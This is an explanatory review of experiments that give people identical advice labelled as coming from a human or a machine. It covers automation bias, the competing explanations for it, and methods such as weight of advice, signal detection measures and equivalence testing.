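# Experiments That Give Identical Advice Under a Human or a Machine Label

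## What question do source-label experiments answer?

In a source-label experiment, researchers give every participant the same advice and change only its stated source (the "source label"), which might be a computer program, an AI system, an expert, a novice, or another participant. They use the method to work out why people follow automated advice, especially when it is wrong.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-ray cases, each with a short clinical history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were correct and two were wrong. Some physicians read that the suggestions came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model with a diagnostic record "on par with experts in the field". Others read that the same suggestions came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist with the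 same record. Each physician saw only one of these labels across all eight cases. Human experts had in fact prepared all of the advice, including the wrong suggestions.

The label had no statistically significant effect on how often the physicians got the diagnosis right, but they were much more accurate when the advice was correct. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label, but they did not rely on it any less.

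Physicians who were told the advice came from Dr. Johnson responded in much the same way as those who were told it came from CHEST-AI. This makes it harder to say that the CHEST-AI group trusted the machine too much, as that group's results alone might suggest.

### Kinds of error

The usual name for what the CHEST-AI group did is automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ..." (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). By this definition, a person who sees the machine's answer stops looking for evidence and weighing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The definitions overlap, but failing to look at contrary evidence is different from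 looking at it and discounting it.

Automation bias appears as two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite what that information shows. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with both kinds. Eighty students worked through a simple flight simulation in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated monitor that announced the events, and half had only the gauges and a map. The monitor did not announce six of the events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

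The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the monitor was not. Skitka had nothing to compare this number with, because students without a monitor received no wrong instructions. We learn that people often follow a faulty machine, but not whether they follow it because it is a machine. To find out, we can compare them with a group that receives the same wrong instructions from a person.

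In the usage Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced in 1997, misuse is relying on an aid when one would do better to ignore it, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one would do better to follow it. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues measured misuse as the probability that a person errs given that the aid has erred, and disuse as the probability that a person errs given that the aid was right. Both rates matter for source labels because the word "computer" might just as well lead people to reject good advice as to follow bad advice.

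### Four explanations

Mosier and Skitka offered three possible reasons why someone would follow a wrong instruction when an accurate gauge is in plain view. Dzindolet and colleagues developed these reasons into a general framework.

The simplest explanation for relying too much on advice is that following it saves work. Psychologists call people "cognitive misers", and a ready-made answer spares them from gathering and combining information. They save all of that work when they adopt the answer on sight, and some of it when they only give the answer more weight than it deserves. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a study in which pilots who received a computer's poor route plan explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan. Findings on divided attention also support this explanation. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency about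 automation occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

This effort account does not require the cues to come from a machine. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they say they would expect people to rely on human and automated decisions alike. In effect, they predict that source labels should make no difference.

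The authority account gives the machine a special role, since it holds that people follow the computer because they take it for an expert. In the version that Dzindolet and colleagues defend, people's reliance on an aid depends on how reliable they think it is compared with themselves. Someone who believes a program is right nine times in ten will still ignore it if they think their own record is better. People tend to overrate their own ability, which pushes them toward disuse. They may also overrate machines before using them, which pushes them toward misuse. For instance, students about to search photographs for camouflaged soldiers expected far fewer errors from a machine aid than from a human one.

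Mosier and Skitka's remaining proposal concerns responsibility. When people work in groups, each member tends to feel less answerable for the result and to put in less effort, which social psychologists call social loafing. A person who works with a computer as a sort of team may loaf in the same way. Dzindolet and colleagues apply a theory of motivation in which people work less hard when they think their effort is dispensable, when the team's success will not bring a reward, or when the reward is not worth the work. They also point out one way the parallel is imperfect, which is that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, and in a human-computer team this is usually easy to tell. It is also unclear whether people feel that a program can share the blame as a colleague can, so some experimenters have directly varied the chance to share blame.

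Skitka came close to asking people directly which of these moved them, using a questionnaire after the flight simulation. Students who made more commission errors were more likely to believe that following the monitor made them accurate, which fits the authority account, and that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the tasks, which fits the responsibility account. Both beliefs correlated with the same errors in the same 39 people, and such correlations can't show which belief led to the errors, or whether the students formed both beliefs afterwards to make sense of what they had done.

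A fourth explanation is anchoring, which comes from research on judgment rather than automation. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974: people's estimates shift toward a number they have already seen, even if it is irrelevant. Advice from a machine is often a number, and it may sway people for that reason alone. Gaube and colleagues suggest that diagnostic advice may work similarly, by fixing the physician's mind on one disease and directing attention to whatever in the image fits it.

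Anchoring is hard to tell apart from automation bias when every piece of advice carries a machine label. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. After seeing the AI's figure, the experts abandoned a correct first judgment for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues treat reliance on the AI as an indicator of both anchoring and automation bias. The experiment shows that the figure influenced the experts, but none of them saw the same figure under a colleague's name, so we can't tell how much of that influence came from the number itself and how much from the AI label.

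Much larger datasets have the same gap. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, read an AI's verdict, and judge again. Over about 60,000 pairs of judgments, people moved their stated probability toward the verdict by an average of 7 percentage points. Kovach and colleagues say they did not design the experiment to show how AI advice differs from other advice whose workings people don't know. More data of the same kind would measure this shift more precisely but would not explain what caused it.

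### What changing the label can separate

The way out is to hold everything fixed except the label and subtract. Suppose, as a simplification, that a group's reliance on some advice is the sum of three parts. *A* is the pull of having seen the advice at all, *E* is the part due to the work it saves, and *B* is the part due to beliefs about the source, including beliefs about who will bear the blame. Then:

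Reliance under the machine label = *A* + *E* + *B*(machine)

Reliance under the human label = *A* + *E* + *B*(human)

Label effect = *B*(machine) − *B*(human)

*A* and *E* drop out because both groups saw the same advice and would have had to do the same work to replace it. Real reliance is surely not a simple sum, but the subtraction shows why so much has to stay equal. If the machine's advice is right more often, appears sooner or is easier to read, *A* and *E* differ between the groups and no longer cancel. Timing needs particular care. Dzindolet and colleagues report more misuse than disuse when people saw an aid's answer before giving their own, and the reverse in experiments where they saw it afterward, although those experiments also measured reliance in a different way.

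The four explanations now make different predictions, at least in their pure forms.

| Account | Why people follow the advice | Prediction when only the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | It saves the work of deciding | Equal reliance under every label |
| Anchoring | Any answer they have seen pulls their own toward it | Equal reliance under every label |
| Authority | They believe the source is more reliable than they are | More reliance on whichever source seems more reliable |
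| Responsibility | They feel that someone or something else shares the task or the blame | More reliance on whichever source seems to carry more of it |

The authority and responsibility accounts predict a difference, but its direction depends on the human source the machine is compared with. A person who thinks computers are better than novices and worse than specialists should follow the machine more when the human is a novice and less when the human is a specialist, and the authority account predicts both results. It can even predict no difference. Gaube and colleagues described CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson as having equally good records, so a physician who believed both descriptions had no reason to think either was more competent. Their result is consistent with anchoring, but it is weaker evidence against authority than it first appears.

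Nor does the absence of a label effect mean that automation bias is absent. Imagine, with invented numbers, that 20% of physicians would reach a certain wrong diagnosis unaided, and that 50% reach it after a wrong suggestion, whichever label the suggestion carries. The label effect is zero, and the suggestion has still misled 30 physicians in every hundred. Those who took it from the machine in place of examining the image have shown automation bias in exactly Mosier and Skitka's sense, and it is no defense that they would have done the same for Dr. Johnson. What the zero does suggest is that the cause is not peculiar to machines, and this affects the choice of remedy. Teaching physicians to be warier of AI would not help much if their opinion of AI was never the problem. Gaube and colleagues propose instead that systems might give advice only on request. (Their own trial had no unaided group,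 so it shows that physicians did far better with right advice than with wrong, and leaves open how they would have done with none.)

The subtraction requires *E* to be the same in both groups, but it may differ because a label can also change how much work people put into checking. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to make less effort when they work with an aid they consider better than themselves, just as they free-ride on a more capable teammate. A physician who thinks highly of CHEST-AI might glance at the X-ray, while one advised by Dr. Johnson would enlarge it and look again. The experiment would then record a label effect, which would appear in the table as an effect of authority, even though it arose because a belief about authority led physicians to check less carefully.

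Skitka has some evidence that the errors come from a failure to check. In a follow-up study, 70 students imagined piloting an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students were told how reliable each source was and had to choose which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01, and the students mostly went with the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people made commission errors in the flight simulation because they hadn't checked the gauges, not because they had read and discounted them. The inference is a bit generous, since stating the computer's reliability leaves little room for students' own assumptions about computers to affect the choice, and gauges are instruments too, so the study didn't set a machine against a person.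 But if Skitka is right, beliefs about a source may have most of their effect before people weigh the evidence, by determining whether they look at the other evidence at all. To detect this, an experiment has to record how long people spend on the image, or which of the other sources they open, as well as their final answers.

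## How is the advice held constant, and how is reliance measured?

### Where the advice comes from

The easiest way to give two groups equally good advice is to give both the right answer. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) showed people photographs of crowds and asked how many people were in each. After a first guess, participants saw the true count as advice and could guess again. Some read that the number came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images", and others that it was the average guess of 5000 other people. Since the advice was always right, neither source could appear more accurate than the other. But correct advice can't cause commission errors, so this design could only show how readily people accept it. In a later experiment, Bogert and colleagues gave advice that was double the true count on half of the questions.

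Real advisers make mistakes that are less mechanical. To include such mistakes, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, averaged the answers of about 50 people to questions such as which city a photograph showed or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They shifted about half of these averages toward or away from the right answer, then showed them to new participants as advice from either an AI or a human. The advice was right between 73% and 81% of the time, depending on the task. The averages tend to be wrong on questions that fool most people, so their errors are believable under a human label. They may be less believable under an AI label, and the design can't show how people respond to the stranger errors a program might make. In a further experiment with dermatologists, Vodrahalli and colleagues instead showed a real image-classification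 model's output under both labels.

Identical advice is closer to some people's own opinions than to others'. A true count of 400, for example, is close to the first guess of someone who estimates well and far from other people's. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, removed this difference by generating advice from each person's own estimate. Participants estimated the distance between two European capitals, and a program added or subtracted between 5% and 75% of that estimate to produce the supposed adviser's answer. Everyone therefore faced the same amounts of disagreement, but the accuracy of the advice varied because it depended on the person's first estimate.

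### What participants know, and when

Vodrahalli and colleagues told both groups that the advice was 80% accurate. If everyone accepts the figure, a label effect can't come from a general belief that computers are more accurate than people, a belief the authority account largely relies on. Bogert and colleagues gave no figure, so their participants could rely on their existing beliefs. Such beliefs considerably affect how much people use advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way toward advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Even with the stated figure, Vodrahalli's participants were more likely to use the advice if they thought its source was the better one for the task.

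Researchers also have to decide whether each person sees one label or several. Bogert and colleagues used one label per person in their first experiment and both labels, on different photographs, in their second. People who see only one label have little reason to suspect that the experiment is about labels, but people differ widely in how much they follow any advice, and those differences can hide a small label effect. Showing both labels lets researchers compare the same person's responses under each. However, participants can then see what is being compared, and may answer as they think a sensible person should. The contrast between questions may also change how people use advice. Rebholz and Hütter (2022) found that people gave less weight to advice they had not expected, in experiments where each person expected advice on some questions but not on others.

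The style of written advice can reveal its source. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a design that separates style from label, using financial advice written in the styles of an AI, an expert and an online community. One group saw the correct labels, another saw none, and a third saw wrong ones. The researchers also rotated the styles so that each financial scenario appeared in every style for some participants.

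Most experiments with numerical advice use what psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which the participant (the "judge") answers, sees the advice, and answers again. The first answer shows what the person thought before seeing the advice, but asking for it also changes what the experiment can find out. Someone who has already estimated the crowd saves little effort by following the advice, so the effort account can explain hardly any of their reliance on it. Everyone has also looked at the evidence at least once, so if Skitka was right that people make commission errors because they don't check, this procedure prevents the lapse that causes them.

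Showing the advice first leaves room for that lapse, but participants then give no first answer. In five studies, *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) found that people who saw the advice first adjusted away from it and made fewer estimates close to it than people who had answered beforehand. Yet the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, a summary of the same research, reports that people who answered first were less influenced by bad advice. So we can't assume that one order always produces more reliance than the other.

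A participant's first answer is sure to be unaffected by advice only on the first question. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, argue that people learn from advice and make better first estimates later on. Bogert and colleagues found that, over the whole session, people with the algorithm label were more confident in their first guesses and spent slightly less time on each photograph, although the groups had not differed on the first one. The label had begun to change the baseline that the experimenters used to measure its effect.

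Feedback raises a similar difficulty because it lets people learn how good an aid really is. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, displayed "Correct!" or "Incorrect!" after every decision. In a label experiment, what people learned from this feedback would gradually replace the beliefs that the label had brought to mind. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions, which lets those beliefs persist. People can still compare the advice with what they see, though, and Bogert's participants gave less weight to the doubled counts than to the true ones.

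### Deception and manipulation checks

In most of these experiments, at least one of the labels is false. Vodrahalli's "AI" advice was usually an average of human answers, and the "human" advice shown to the dermatologists came from a program. Bogert and colleagues explained the manipulation to participants afterward and barred them from the later experiments partly for that reason.

Apart from the ethics, lying about the source of the advice may not work. Participants who don't believe the label will treat the two sources alike, so a group of skeptics would show no label effect even if people elsewhere trust machines far more than they trust each other. To prevent suspicion about their invented adviser, Schultze and colleagues rounded the advice to the nearest ten kilometers, as a person would, and had participants stop a rapid run of numbers to "draw" an adviser from a pool of 100. The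 draw always produced the person ranked seventh. An experimenter could avoid the lie by using only questions on which a real program and a real person had given the same answer, but those are probably the easier questions, and people may use advice differently on hard ones.

A manipulation check tests whether participants registered the condition they were in, for example by asking who gave the advice. A person can pass it by remembering a label they never believed. Of the 611 people who started Bogert's first experiment, 21 were excluded from the analysis for failing the check, and 14 for either copying the advice every time or ignoring it every time. Both exclusions could distort the results, though the numbers here are too small to matter much. The people who forget a label may be the ones to whom it made no difference, so removing them can make the effect look bigger. Removing people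 who always copy the advice discards some of the clearest cases of heavy reliance.

### Weight of advice

The usual measure for numerical estimates is the weight of advice:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a photograph shows 100 people, sees advice of 160 and changes their answer to 130. The advice was 60 above their first guess and they moved 30 towards it, so the WOA is 30/60, or 0.5. A person who keeps their first guess scores 0, and one who adopts the advice scores 1.

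The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the advice had been 102 and the person had settled on 105, the WOA would be 5/2, or 2.5, for a change of only five people. If the advice had been 100, the formula would divide by zero, and Bogert and colleagues drop such cases. Nearby advice also makes a score of 0 ambiguous. In Schultze's first experiment, people kept their estimate about 80% of the time when the advice was nearest to it, but they became more confident in it. They had used the advice as confirmation, but their WOA was 0, the same as if they had ignored it.

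People sometimes move past the advice or away from it. In the original example, a final answer of 170 gives a WOA of about 1.17, and a final answer of 90 gives about −0.17. Schultze and colleagues follow a common practice and set such scores to 1 and 0, so a person who moves away from the advice gets the same score as one who ignores it. Vodrahalli and colleagues keep values up to 5 in either direction, because people can end up more confident than their adviser. Bogert and colleagues print a formula that ignores plus and minus signs, which would turn −0.17 into +0.17 and count a move away from the algorithm as reliance on it. They also say they excluded values below −1, which the printed formula can't produce, so they may have used the ordinary formula.

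Even when every WOA score is sound, the average can hide what people did. An average of 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half copied it and half ignored it. Copying is closer to automation bias as Mosier and Skitka defined it. Himmelstein (2022) therefore models advice-taking in two stages. People first decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues of over 100,000 observations from 49 studies, found that compromise was the most common response overall, but that declining was more common in some studies. Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly measure first whether a person moved the answer slider by at least 3.5% of its length, and then how far those people moved it. In their data, the label mainly affected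 whether people moved the slider at all.

Another remedy is to stop calculating a ratio for each answer. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue that such ratios cause several measurement problems, and propose estimating the weight by regression from many answers together:

Final estimate = *ω* × advice + (1 − *ω*) × first estimate + error

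Here *ω* serves as the WOA. When the advice nearly coincides with the first estimate, that answer has little influence on *ω*, whereas the ratio might have been enormous. The source label can raise or lower *ω*, and Rebholz (2023) uses the method this way to compare advice from algorithms and humans.

### Agreement, errors and discrimination

When a decision has only two possible answers, such as whether a soldier is present in a photograph, the simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice. Agreement overstates reliance because two competent judges often agree without influencing each other. If a person and an aid are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of cases even if the person never sees the advice. A more informative measure is switching, the share of initial disagreements in which the person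 ends up accepting the advice. Measuring it requires the person to give an answer before seeing the advice.

Neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the advice. To find out, researchers separate the cases in which the aid was right from those in which it was wrong, as Dzindolet and colleagues do with their rates of misuse and disuse. In a yes/no task, every error is either agreeing with wrong advice or rejecting right advice.

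Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the two kinds of case. It describes a yes/no decision by the hit rate (how often a person says yes when the signal is there) and the false alarm rate (how often they say yes when it isn't). From these it calculates two quantities:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), measures how well the person tells the two situations apart. The response criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence they want before saying yes. A negative *c* means they say yes readily.

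Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, with or without an aid whose verdict appeared before each image. They truthfully told participants that the aid was 93% accurate. The aid raised *d′* by 0.48 in the first experiment, but participants would have done even better by copying it every time. They also called an image orange on weaker evidence after an orange verdict than after a blue one, and the two criteria differed by 1.26. If a machine label widened this gap, people would be relying more on the machine's verdict. Bartlett and McCarley caution against drawing strong conclusions from the gap, because any strategy that makes people tend to agree with an aid will produce one, including deferring to it at random.

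The same formulas can describe how people judge the advice. Agreeing with right advice counts as a hit, and agreeing with wrong advice counts as a false alarm. *d′* then measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and *c* measures how reluctant they are to accept any of it. The table shows three invented results for 100 yes/no questions on which the advice is right 80 times.

| Result | Agree when advice is right | Agree when advice is wrong | *d′* | *c* | Correct answers |
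|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 72 |
| Machine label, more agreement | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 78 |
| Machine label, better discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80 |

In the second row, the machine label raises agreement by ten percentage points whether the advice is right or wrong. People are no better at telling good advice from bad, and they make 50% more commission errors. They still get six more questions right because most of the advice was good. If the advice had been right only half the time, the first two rows would both show 75 correct answers. Readers of an experiment that reports only overall accuracy could easily mistake the second row for the third, in which people accept more of the good advice and no more of the bad.

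(In this example *d′* stays exactly the same because the first two rows mirror each other around 50%: 80% is as far above it as 20% is below, and 70% is as far above it as 30% is below. Rises from 80% to 90% and from 40% to 50% would increase *d′* a little, from about 1.1 to 1.3. It is therefore worth reporting the two agreement rates as well.)

### Telling a label effect from anchoring

When advice is a number, an experimenter can vary the number as well as the label. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, asked 273 people to estimate a team's chance of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics. Before answering, participants saw a forecast attributed to a fictitious AI or a fictitious human expert, or saw no forecast. The researchers calculated a realistic probability for each match from betting odds and displayed a number somewhat above or below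 it. The higher and lower numbers were about 15 percentage points apart on average.

Leaving out the terms for differences between people and between matches, their model is:

Estimate = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × Level + *β*₂ × Source + *β*₃ × (Level × Source)

Level is whether the number was high or low, and Source is the label. If people pay more attention to the AI, their estimates will rise more after a high AI number and fall more after a low one. These changes cancel out in the average for the AI label, so *β*₂ would not reflect them. The interaction *β*₃ would, because it measures how much the gap between estimates after high and low numbers differs by label. If the numbers act only as anchors, the gap should be the same under both labels and *β*₃ should be zero. In this experiment the gap averaged 4.75 points. It was about 5.4 under the AI label and 4.1 under the expert label, a difference of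 1.32 points that was not statistically significant.

The 4.75 points can't all be attributed to anchoring, because someone who thinks that any forecaster knows more about field hockey than they do will also move toward the number, and with good reason. The answers given without a forecast can't separate these effects, because they show only what people think when they have seen no number. A better control is a number that appears without a source, or one that participants know to be arbitrary. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same numbers as advice or as arbitrary anchors in four experiments. People gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still influenced their final answers, so part of the effect came from the number alone. Whether the adviser was a human or a computer made no difference.

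A version without a label also shows which of two labels causes a difference. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that people rated the overall quality of AI-written advice nearly half a standard deviation higher when it carried an expert label than when it carried none. Comparing only the AI and expert labels could not have shown whether the expert label raised ratings or the AI label lowered them. The control isn't perfectly neutral, since readers who see no label may guess who wrote the advice.

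### Small effects and null results

Label effects are often small, so detecting them takes many participants. Bogert and colleagues calculated that they needed 235 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many, about 940 per group. If Gaube's 138 radiologists were divided evenly between the two labels, that study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Vodrahalli's study had only 37 dermatologists. They responded to AI and human advice at almost identical rates, 29.7% and 29.8%, but the estimate is so imprecise that the AI label could have doubled the odds of a response or cut them by a third.

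Detecting interactions takes even more data. In power simulations, Wunderlich and colleagues found they could expect to detect an interaction of about a fifth of the model's residual standard deviation. That is roughly 3.2 percentage points, or two-thirds of the average effect of seeing a high number instead of a low one, so a label could noticeably change people's reliance without the effect being detected.

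Researchers who want to claim that a label makes no difference need more than a nonsignificant result. In an equivalence test, they choose the smallest difference they would care about and test whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. They usually do this by checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits. They have to set the limits before seeing the data, because a wide enough margin will always pass.

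For Wunderlich's experiment, the interval runs from about 0.2 points in the expert's favor to 2.9 points in the AI's. The two labels fail the test with a margin of 2 points and pass with a margin of 3, but it would be odd to call a 3-point difference negligible when it is over 60% of the average effect. Wunderlich and colleagues describe the two effects as "of similar size", which is true of the estimates. Their data rule out a substantial advantage for the expert, but the AI could still have a fairly large one.

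## What does a source label change besides the name?

A patient who hears that a computer made a diagnosis can guess several other things about the source. The computer has probably processed more cases than any doctor has seen. It doesn't get tired, earn money from an extra operation, or risk losing a license over a mistake. It may also make mistakes that no doctor would make. Any of these guesses could change how far the patient follows the diagnosis, and a researcher who replaces "a doctor" with "a computer" changes all of them at once.

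A label can therefore change several beliefs at once. People may infer from it how accurate and objective the source is, how much it knows about the subject, and whether it tends to err on the same questions as they do. They may also infer how much effort went into the advice, whether anyone had a motive for giving it, and who will answer for a mistake. In the simplified sum from the first section, these beliefs all belong to *B*, the part of reliance that comes from beliefs about the source. The label effect shows only the net difference. Someone who considers a program more objective than a doctor but worse at unusual cases might follow both equally, and the researcher would see no effect even though the label had changed two beliefs.

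### What people believe about machines

*Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) studied how 84 people judged advice from a human adviser and from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists' knowledge. Participants thought the expert system was more objective and rational than the human, although both gave the same argument. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), the participants were considering logic problems, and they also agreed more with the argument when it came from the expert system.

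The label could also change what people thought of the problem. Participants found a problem easier when the advice was attributed to an "expert system" and took the form of production rules, the if-then statements that such programs use. A person who thinks a problem is easy may see less reason to check the answer, so this belief could affect effort as well as trust. Some of the difference may be due to the word "expert" in the system's name, since the human adviser had no such title.

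The best-known account of such beliefs is the machine heuristic. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, a theory of how features of digital media affect credibility, proposed that people apply a rule of thumb when they notice that a machine is the source. If a machine chose a news story, they reason, "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". Waddell (2026) infers from this that readers should find automated news less biased than news by a human writer, but warns that heuristics don't have the same influence in all conditions.

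For years, researchers mostly inferred the machine heuristic from the label effects it was supposed to explain. *Machine heuristic* (2024) avoids this circularity by presenting a seven-item scale that measures the heuristic separately. The team first asked 270 people open-ended questions about machines, then tested possible items on 448 people and checked the resulting structure on another 411. They also identified six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Because "rigid" and "superfluous" are negative, even the general stereotype gives people reasons to reject a machine's advice.

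If the heuristic causes label effects, they should be largest among people who hold it. Penn State reports such a pattern in an experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim on giving personal information to an online travel agent. Whether the agent was a machine or a human made no difference to people who didn't hold the heuristic. If one person in four held it and moved 20 percentage points further toward a machine's advice, while the label didn't affect anyone else, the average label effect would be only 5 points, which most experiments would be too small to detect.

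In *Normalizing AI*, a more recent experiment, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people an accurate or inaccurate tweet attributed to a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible and less biased, but the label had no significant effect in the full sample. Ratings differed between the labels only among strong endorsers, in an analysis the researchers ran after seeing the main results. Jung and colleagues suggest that people now apply the heuristic with little regard to whether the source is human. It's also possible that their scale partly measures a general readiness to believe what one reads, which would raise ratings under both labels.

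### When a label effect is reasonable

Even a large label effect need not be a bias. Suppose that, in the crowd-counting task from the previous section, a person's guesses have errors with a standard deviation (SD) of 20 people and are no more likely to be too high than too low. The adviser's estimates are also right on average, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the person gives the advice a weight of *w* and their own estimate the remaining 1 − *w*, the variance of the final error is:

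Error variance = (1 − *w*)² × own variance + *w*² × adviser variance

The variance is the square of the SD. With a low *w*, most of the person's own error remains, and with a high one, most of the adviser's error replaces it. Setting the derivative of the error variance to zero gives the weight that makes it smallest:

Best *w* = own variance / (own variance + adviser variance)

The person's own estimates have an SD of 20, so their variance is 400. If the person expects the adviser to have an SD of 20 as well, the best weight on the advice is 400/800, or 0.5. If they expect an SD of 10, the adviser's variance is 100 and the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. Someone who guessed 100 and saw advice of 160 should move to 130 in the first case and to 148 in the second. So if sensible people expect "another participant" to be as accurate as themselves and "an algorithm" to make errors half as large,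 they would show a label effect of 0.3.

Those people would still lose accuracy in the experiment, because the advice is the same under both labels. If its real SD is 20, a person who gives it a weight of 0.8 ends up with errors of about 16.5, compared with 14.1 at a weight of 0.5 and 20 if they had ignored the advice. They misjudged how accurate the algorithm would be. Their expectation may still be true of algorithms outside the laboratory, because the experimenter has deliberately separated the label from the quality of the advice, and the two usually go together elsewhere.

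To show that a label effect is a bias, researchers would need evidence that people give the machine more weight than their own expectations justify, or that those expectations are wrong about real systems. They could test the first by asking participants how far off they expect each source to be, then comparing the weight those expectations justify with the weight participants actually give. A label that increases the weight may also make people more accurate. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave neutrally described advisers an average weight of 37%, which is too low when the adviser is as accurate as the participant. A label that raised it to 50% would be an improvement in that case.

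The calculation changes when the two sets of errors are correlated, for example because the person and the adviser both underestimate dense crowds. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, and let *C* = *ρ* × own SD × adviser SD. Then:

Best *w* = (own variance − *C*) / (own variance + adviser variance − 2*C*)

The table gives the best weight for a person whose own SD is 20.

| Expected SD of the adviser | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.25 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
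|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (better than the person) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 20 (equally good) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 (worse) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Combining two estimates helps because some of their errors cancel, but shared errors don't. As the errors become more correlated, the best weight moves toward the more accurate source. If both sources are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5, but combining them helps less. The SD of the final estimate is then 14.1 when the errors are uncorrelated and 17.3 when their correlation, *ρ*, is 0.5.

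Overlap in errors also affects how confident a person should be when the adviser agrees. If two judges are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and their errors are unrelated, they are right in about 94% of the cases where they agree. If they always err together, the figure stays at 80%. A person who thinks a machine makes different mistakes from their own could therefore be right to feel more reassured by its agreement than by a colleague's, even if both are equally accurate.

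People respond to whether an adviser's errors resemble human ones. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) built decision aids that were equally accurate but erred on different questions. Some erred on questions most people get wrong, some on questions most people get right, and some at random. The 901 participants predicted people's ages, criminal reoffending or dating preferences, and those who used the aids began with 25 practice questions with feedback. They rated the aids with human-like errors as more accurate and more useful, and were more likely to give up their own answer when such an aid gave a different one. However, aids with unusual errors differed from people's answers more often, so they had more influence overall.

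The participants' preference for human-like errors may have been sensible rather than prejudiced. If a more accurate aid tends to make the same errors as its user, it is more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose someone who is right on 70% of questions uses an aid that is right on 84%. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 36% of questions, and the aid is right in 69% of those disagreements. If their errors overlap so much that both are wrong on 12% of questions, they disagree on only 22%, and the aid is right in 82% of them.

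Every aid in that research was a machine, and participants could learn from practice where it made mistakes. In a label experiment, they usually have to guess where the adviser will make mistakes. They may assume that the questions they find hard are also hard for another participant, but that different questions are hard for an algorithm. The researcher rarely knows what they assumed.

### Telling people that the sources are equally accurate

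*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives a general account of this problem. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if changing the feature under study doesn't change people's beliefs about the background features. Researchers need this condition to isolate the effect of one belief. Randomly assigning people to the versions doesn't provide it, because randomization makes the two groups comparable but doesn't stop them from imagining different situations.

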